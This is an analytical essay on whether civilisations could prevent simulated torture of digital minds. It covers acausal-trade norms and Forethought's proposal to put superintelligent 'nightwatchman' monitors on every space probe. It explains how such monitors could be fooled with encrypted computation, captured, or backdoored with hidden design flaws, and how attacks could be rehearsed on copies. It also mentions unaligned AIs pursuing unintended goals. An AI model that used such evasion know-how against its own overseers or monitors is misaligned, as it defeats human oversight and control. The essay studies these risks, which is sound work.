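The ability to torture can also make the players worse off. If each can torture minds that the other cares about, at a loss of 100 to the other, the payoff a player can guarantee itself falls from 1 to −99. An arrangement that leaves a player with −50 can then be stable, because the threatened punishment is worse. Tennenholtz's equilibria rely on a check for identical code, which Critch calls fragile, but a more robust way of enforcing agreements would not make them less harmful.

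Critch's case for humane norms therefore has to rest on his unproven claims about Schelling points and about what helps civilisations survive. Those claims are fairly convincing for theft between equals but much less so for torture, because a civilisation could torture simulated minds without disturbing any arrangement that it or its neighbours depend on.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked Critch why distant civilisations would settle on norms. Each might instead work out its ultimate values, write them down as a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) and merge it with everyone else's. They would then all pursue the combined goal and would not need separate rules about consent.

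Critch replied that merging is itself risky and requires boundaries. Imagine that two civilisations have 100 units of resources to divide, and each values a unit at 1. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, one of them can alter itself to value each unit at 10 and take all 100. If they maximise the product instead, as in the Nash bargaining solution, this change makes no difference to the split and each gets 50. Before merging, the civilisations have to choose between these methods and decide whose utility functions to accept. They also have to check that no group among them would do better by breaking away and merging in opposition. Critch concluded that rules about boundaries are more fundamental than a merged utility function.

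This reply shows that merging needs some ground rules, but not that those rules would include a norm against torture. Under the product rule, each side measures its gains from what would happen without a deal. If a civilisation would torture people without a deal, the others would have to offer it something to stop.

Wei Dai also objects that most civilisations at our stage may lose control of the AI they build. Most distant traders could then be unaligned AIs, with goals their makers never intended, and it would be even harder to guess which norms they would accept. Another commenter expected that the AIs that expand most aggressively would control most of the resources, which would give their values the most weight.

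Critch concedes that humans often break such norms and that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. An unaligned AI might still recognise some of them for selfish reasons, as a machine built to make paperclips would benefit from a norm against stealing from its factories. But that gives it no reason to protect minds that cannot threaten its factories or supply it with wire. The reviewer of Critch's argument adds that an agent with little to fear from others has less reason to be nice to them, and that humans may not be advanced enough to count. The reviewer also suggests that our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors, whom others may treat badly in turn.

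### The cosmic host and Oesterheld's compromise

In 2024 Bostrom asked what humanity might owe to a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences or agreements carry the most weight at the largest scales. The host might consist of advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or one or more divine beings. He argued that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms, and that insisting on our own norms at all costs could be arrogant.

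If the host's norms forbid torture, an AI built to be a good cosmic citizen has a further reason never to practise it. But some members of the host may be running simulations themselves, and would then be making rules for their own conduct. If they allow painful research on simulated minds, respecting their norms might mean not interfering with it. Critch's approach runs less risk of this because he looks for rules that the weak as well as the strong could recognise, although he expects larger and more successful civilisations to count for more.

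Under Oesterheld's proposal for multiverse-wide cooperation, each cooperator acts on a compromise among the values of all cooperators. In the simplest version, the compromise adds up their utilities with suitable weights, so it forbids torture only if torture lowers the total. Suppose that 90 of 100 cooperators don't care about some act of torture, eight would each lose 1 if it took place, and two are sadists who would each gain 3. The total would change by 6 − 8 = −2, so the compromise forbids the act. If each sadist gained 5 instead, the total would rise by 2, and the compromise would not forbid it. The result depends on how many civilisations care about distant victims, and on how the weights compare a sadist's pleasure with a compassionate civilisation's distress. The victims' own suffering counts only if they are cooperators or if a cooperator cares about it.

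The compromise has one advantage over a simple vote. Resources go to whichever use raises the total most, so torture would be chosen only if nothing harmless scored higher. If the same computers could give each sadist 4 through a harmless amusement that nobody objects to, the total would rise by 8 instead of 2.

We can only guess whether civilisations' actual values would favour victims. One commenter who had read encyclopaedia articles on many moral philosophies had the impression that none opposed reducing suffering, except in special cases such as retribution. But those philosophies were all human, and the exception for retribution matters because a civilisation that tortures copies of those who defy it may see the torture as deserved.

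## How much surveillance would it take to prevent simulated torture?

An embargo cannot stop a civilisation from simulating torture if it is willing to lose its trading partners. A civilisation has more control over its own descendants, because it can decide what they take with them when they leave for other stars. It could send a system that uses force to prevent torture, but the system would have to monitor what every large computer in the settlement was doing. Nobody has built such a system, so the arguments for and against it are untested.

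### Earl and Andy

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines a trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy will run copies of Earl. But from space, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium, so Andy could run hedonium instead and Earl would struggle to find out.

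Even if someone in Andromeda told Earl about this, the message would take about 2 million years to arrive. Earl would be making hedonium all that time, so Andy would gain a great deal for nothing. Andy's other potential partners might hear even later.

Torture is just as hard to detect. A computer simulating the torture of a million minds uses electricity and gives off heat, as it would when forecasting the weather. Knowing about the torture would not be enough to stop it. Suppose a settlement 2 million light-years away announces that it is torturing 100,000 simulated people. The news takes 2 million years to reach us, and a fleet needs at least as long to get there. By then each victim has suffered for at least 4 million years, or 400 billion years in total, and longer if the simulation runs faster than real time.

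The fleet might also lose. If defenders have the advantage in space warfare, each star system can govern itself without much fear of its neighbours, but that advantage also protects a torturer. Governing from a distance may not work even between neighbouring stars. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, about 17 times as long.

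Forethought expects some settlements to go badly wrong, even if this is unlikely for any one of them, because there could be billions of galaxies with millions of settled star systems each, all slowly drifting away from their founding culture. It concludes that enforcement has to be local and prevent the harm, since punishment would come far too late.

### What the nightwatchman would do

In July 2026, a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggested in passing that every probe sent to settle another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the settlers from seizing other people's resources. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and the project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement borrowed the word from "nightwatchman state", a term the philosopher Robert Nozick used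 for a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people from attack. In August, Forethought developed the suggestion into a plan that also covers suffering.

Under the plan, every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman. Launches might have to wait until people have agreed on the nightwatchman's design and rules, and perhaps until technology has almost stopped advancing, so that they know which dangers it must guard against. Sending the nightwatchmen later would be risky, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower them. Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or cannot build copies of themselves.

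After arrival, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone in the settlement. This may require it to monitor industrial growth and any new superintelligent systems, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. It or a trusted delegate must also audit how the settlers use their computers. The audit matters most for simulated torture, since nothing outside the computer would reveal the torture.

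The nightwatchman forbids the settlers to violate property rights, destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. (They might be able to destroy the universe by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25% chance that the best possible technology could trigger it.) Probes may not leave the settlement without their own nightwatchman or waste resources racing for territory. Otherwise the settlers govern themselves.

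Earl and Andy could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce their contract. The one in Andromeda would check which program Andy was running, so Earl would no longer have to predict what Andy would do.

Legitimate authorities can update every nightwatchman's rules, for example to add a prohibition that people have voted for or to watch for a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. But because the universe is expanding, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages, and their nightwatchmen would keep the last rules that reached them.

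Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. After that, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the others. On some plausible cosmological theories, the vast majority of people would live after this point, so only a small fraction would live under surveillance.

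Forethought concedes that the switch-off would not prevent suffering risks. Torture harms its victims wherever they are, even if nothing spreads. If most people live after the nightwatchmen have gone, most potential victims probably do too. To protect them, a civilisation would have to keep the audits running and people under surveillance indefinitely.

### How reliable would it have to be?

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would need 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen, one per system. If each had a one in a trillion chance of failing, about a thousand would fail.

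Surveillance to prevent simulated torture can be less reliable than surveillance to prevent the destruction of the universe. A thousand failures would be far too many if any one of them could destroy the universe. With a thousand failures, a ban on torture would still hold in all but one settlement in a trillion, which would be far better than no ban.

Forethought worries that identical nightwatchmen could all have the same bug. Giving them different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw.

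| | One design everywhere | 100 designs, each guarding 1% of settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some settlements are unguarded | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that all settlements are unguarded | 1% | Almost zero |
| Average share of settlements unguarded | 1% | 1% |

A single surveillance design is much safer than many against vacuum decay, since one unguarded settlement could be enough to destroy everything. The average result for torture is the same with one design or many, but having many makes it very unlikely that every victim is left unprotected.

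Forethought's other main worry is lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while rogue settlers could find loopholes in one that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. A code written before anyone believed that digital minds could suffer would have left them out. Forethought therefore wants long reflection before settling on a final version. A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* would rather learn by trial and error inside the solar system, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong and repeating the process. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* similarly favours handing out space in rounds, so that people can fix mistakes between them.

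Forethought also accepts that surveillance would make the future worse for people who care about privacy or self-determination. It hopes that nightwatchmen would only have to watch large industrial facilities, not every individual. This is more plausible for spacecraft and superweapons than for torture. A machine that launches probes at close to the speed of light is probably huge, but nobody knows how small a computer could run a mind. A billion homes with one tortured mind each would contain as many victims as a single facility with a billion. Bostrom and Shulman say that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers.

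### What counts as torture?

The *AI 2040* scenario has rules against torture and slavery, but its space supplement says even a superintelligent AI might have to think hard about exactly what they cover. For example, it would have to decide which experiences are negative, and whether it matters that a bad experience is necessary for a very good life.

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a digital mind is suffering. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a contented digital actor to play a character in agony, as human actors do, but not if the actor did so by creating an inner model of the character that really suffered. The two performances could look identical, so an inspector would have to examine the actor's mind and know what to look for.

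In an online discussion of the scenario, one participant said that rules against slavery and torture were poorly defined and far from sufficient. Another thought they might work better with a right to leave. But a simulated prisoner could use this right only if someone outside could hear the request, so it would also require an inspector.

Another commenter complained that the supplement barely addresses mind crime. Its question about mitigating factors comes closest, since it might cover suffering inside a model that somebody runs to get a better prediction. The commenter feared that unless the public hears about mind crime directly, people will do nothing or adopt useless measures, such as storing a bit that means "don't add suffering" next to the computer. The commenter also asked whether there was some agreement to avoid the subject, and gave no evidence of one. According to *Contra AI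 2040 on permanent inequality*, though, the team did move its material on space out of the main text, partly because it worried about how readers in Washington would react.

Another criticism concerned the AI systems that are supposed to define torture. The critic argued that if they can do this, they could probably solve most other moral problems with a little more time, and asked why they shouldn't do that before a treaty for the cosmos is negotiated. The critic also saw no explanation of how the systems would become good at philosophy, and doubted that this would happen automatically as they became more intelligent.

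One of the scenario's writers replied that the AI systems might well be able to solve almost all of these problems, and that letting them do so was basically the right approach. The team had described particular rules to make the scenario more concrete. But the writer agreed that making AI systems this good at philosophy might be very hard, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. In the scenario, people have many years to work on this with AI systems of roughly human ability.

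A nightwatchman that accepted Searle's view of consciousness would allow every simulation, because on that view running a program is not enough to produce a mind. If the view is wrong, the nightwatchman would miss every simulated victim, even if it were otherwise perfectly reliable.

### Inspection that reveals only what it has to

Forethought points to structured transparency as a way to keep a nightwatchman to its task. Andrew Trask and colleagues used this term in 2020 for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose without being able to misuse it. For example, a sniffer dog can alert a guard to explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. Trask and colleagues ask whether the inputs stay private, whether the outputs reveal too much, whether each side can check that the inputs and outputs are genuine, and who controls the rules.

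In the simplest version for torture, the nightwatchman reads everything but reports only "yes" or "no". This protects privacy only if the question is fixed. Someone who could choose new questions would need at most 19 to find the partner's four-letter password, which the entrepreneur wanted to steal, even though there are 456,976 possibilities.

Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They compare this to child protection services, because digital minds could be just as helpless as children and their abuse even easier to hide.

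Each side would still have to verify that the inspector on the computer was running the published code. The inspector would also have to avoid creating new victims. If its only way to tell whether a program suffers were to run a detailed model of that program, each inspection might add to the suffering.

Alternatively, operators could be required to prove that their programs are harmless, but no method can do this for every program. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide whether any given program's outputs have a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, reggieraye stresses that greater intelligence doesn't overcome limits of this kind. A nightwatchman would therefore face them too.

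The theorem doesn't apply directly to suffering, which isn't a property of a program's outputs, but a closely related argument does. Suppose a program does a long calculation and starts simulating torture only if the calculation ends. An inspector has to know whether the calculation ends to know whether the torture will happen, and no method can determine that for every program. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question answerable in principle, though often not in a practical amount of time.

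An inspector can get around this by refusing to run any program that comes without a proof, but would then block many harmless programs, as Yudkowsky's nonperson predicates would. A proof also needs an exact definition of what it rules out. Operators could prove that a program stays within a memory limit or matches an approved weather model, but to prove that it contains no suffering they would first need a definition of suffering in terms of computation.

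The commenter who raised mind crime pointed out that hardware does not always run a program as written. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the contents of neighbouring rows, a flaw known as rowhammer. A proof about the code would not cover what the machine does after such an error, so the nightwatchman would have to inspect the hardware as well.

### Could encryption hide a suffering mind?

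Ordinary encryption would not hide a simulation from an inspector with access to the inside of the machine, because a computer has to decrypt a program before running it, and the inspector could read it then. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first showed how to do in 2009, allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If a simulated mind ran this way, an inspector without the key would see only unintelligible data. Bostrom and Shulman do not discuss this method, but they warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

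Encrypted computation is much slower than ordinary computation. If it took 10,000 times as much computing, an operator who could run a million minds openly could run only 100 encrypted, though better methods might reduce this overhead. The inspector could still see how much hardware and electricity the operator was using, but not what they were being used for.

A nightwatchman could therefore ban any large computation that it cannot read, unless the operator hands over the key or supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden program is on an approved list. Settlers would then bear the burden of proving that their computers were not simulating torture. Those who handed over their keys would also lose their best protection against a corrupted nightwatchman.

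An encrypted mind might not suffer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the amount of consciousness a computation produces might depend on how unambiguously the hardware carries it out. Without the key, nothing in an encrypted machine obviously corresponds to a thought or a pain. If that makes the computation more ambiguous, encryption might reduce the suffering as well as hide it, but an inspector could not safely assume that it does.

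### Who controls the nightwatchman?

Anyone who took control of the nightwatchmen would have access to every mind in every settlement, and nobody could resist. They could steal secrets or copy people against their will, which Bostrom and Shulman regard as equivalent to kidnapping when the people are digital. They could also torture anyone, because they would control the system meant to detect it.

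Forethought says no government should have this power today, since technology built to catch terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects people will probably learn to build secure AI systems that provably stick to a precisely defined task. If that proves impossible, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.

A faction could take control by creating enough voters to repeal the ban on torture. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, one person, one vote cannot survive without limits on creating such minds.

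Another way would be to hide a flaw in the design. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this danger for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. If the parties build one together, the more skilled party might secretly add a weakness that the other cannot find. It may be safer for the less skilled party to design the system and the more skilled party to inspect it, provided the less skilled party can build one that is good enough.

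Attackers could also look for unintended weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind can experiment on it until an attack works, then use that attack on all the other copies. If all nightwatchmen were identical, a group that obtained one copy could practise on it before attacking the rest.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much torture there would be otherwise. Suppose that without nightwatchmen, one settlement in a thousand would torture people on a large scale, and that nightwatchmen would prevent all of it unless somebody captured them. If the captor would use every settlement for torture, nightwatchmen reduce the expected number of torturing settlements only if the chance of capture is below 0.1%. If the captor would use only one settlement in a hundred, the chance must be below 10%. This comparison leaves out everything else a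 tyrant might do, such as ruling all the other settlements forever. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better tools for coordination could make despots harder to overthrow even without a nightwatchman.

They recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI security force. Inspection could also be separated from enforcement. One system would read private computers and answer only yes or no, while a second system, unable to read the computers, could cut their power. Anyone who wanted to take over the whole force would then have to capture both systems. But the enforcer would still have to be strong enough to overcome a settlement that resisted, and whoever captured it could use that strength for other purposes.

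### Civilisations out of reach

A nightwatchman protects only the settlements it travels to. It has no power over people who left before the rule existed, or over aliens who never agreed to it. Many of the civilisations that matter for acausal trade are so far away that no probe could reach them. Alice could still torture simulated minds in her own region to punish Bob, even if every settlement in his region had a nightwatchman.

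A nightwatchman could stop Bob's own descendants from torturing anyone, whether to carry out a threat, to please a distant trading partner or to improve a prediction. If Oesterheld is right that similar agents tend to make similar choices, Bob's decision to send nightwatchmen is also some evidence that civilisations like his will send them. It is much weaker evidence about civilisations that think differently.
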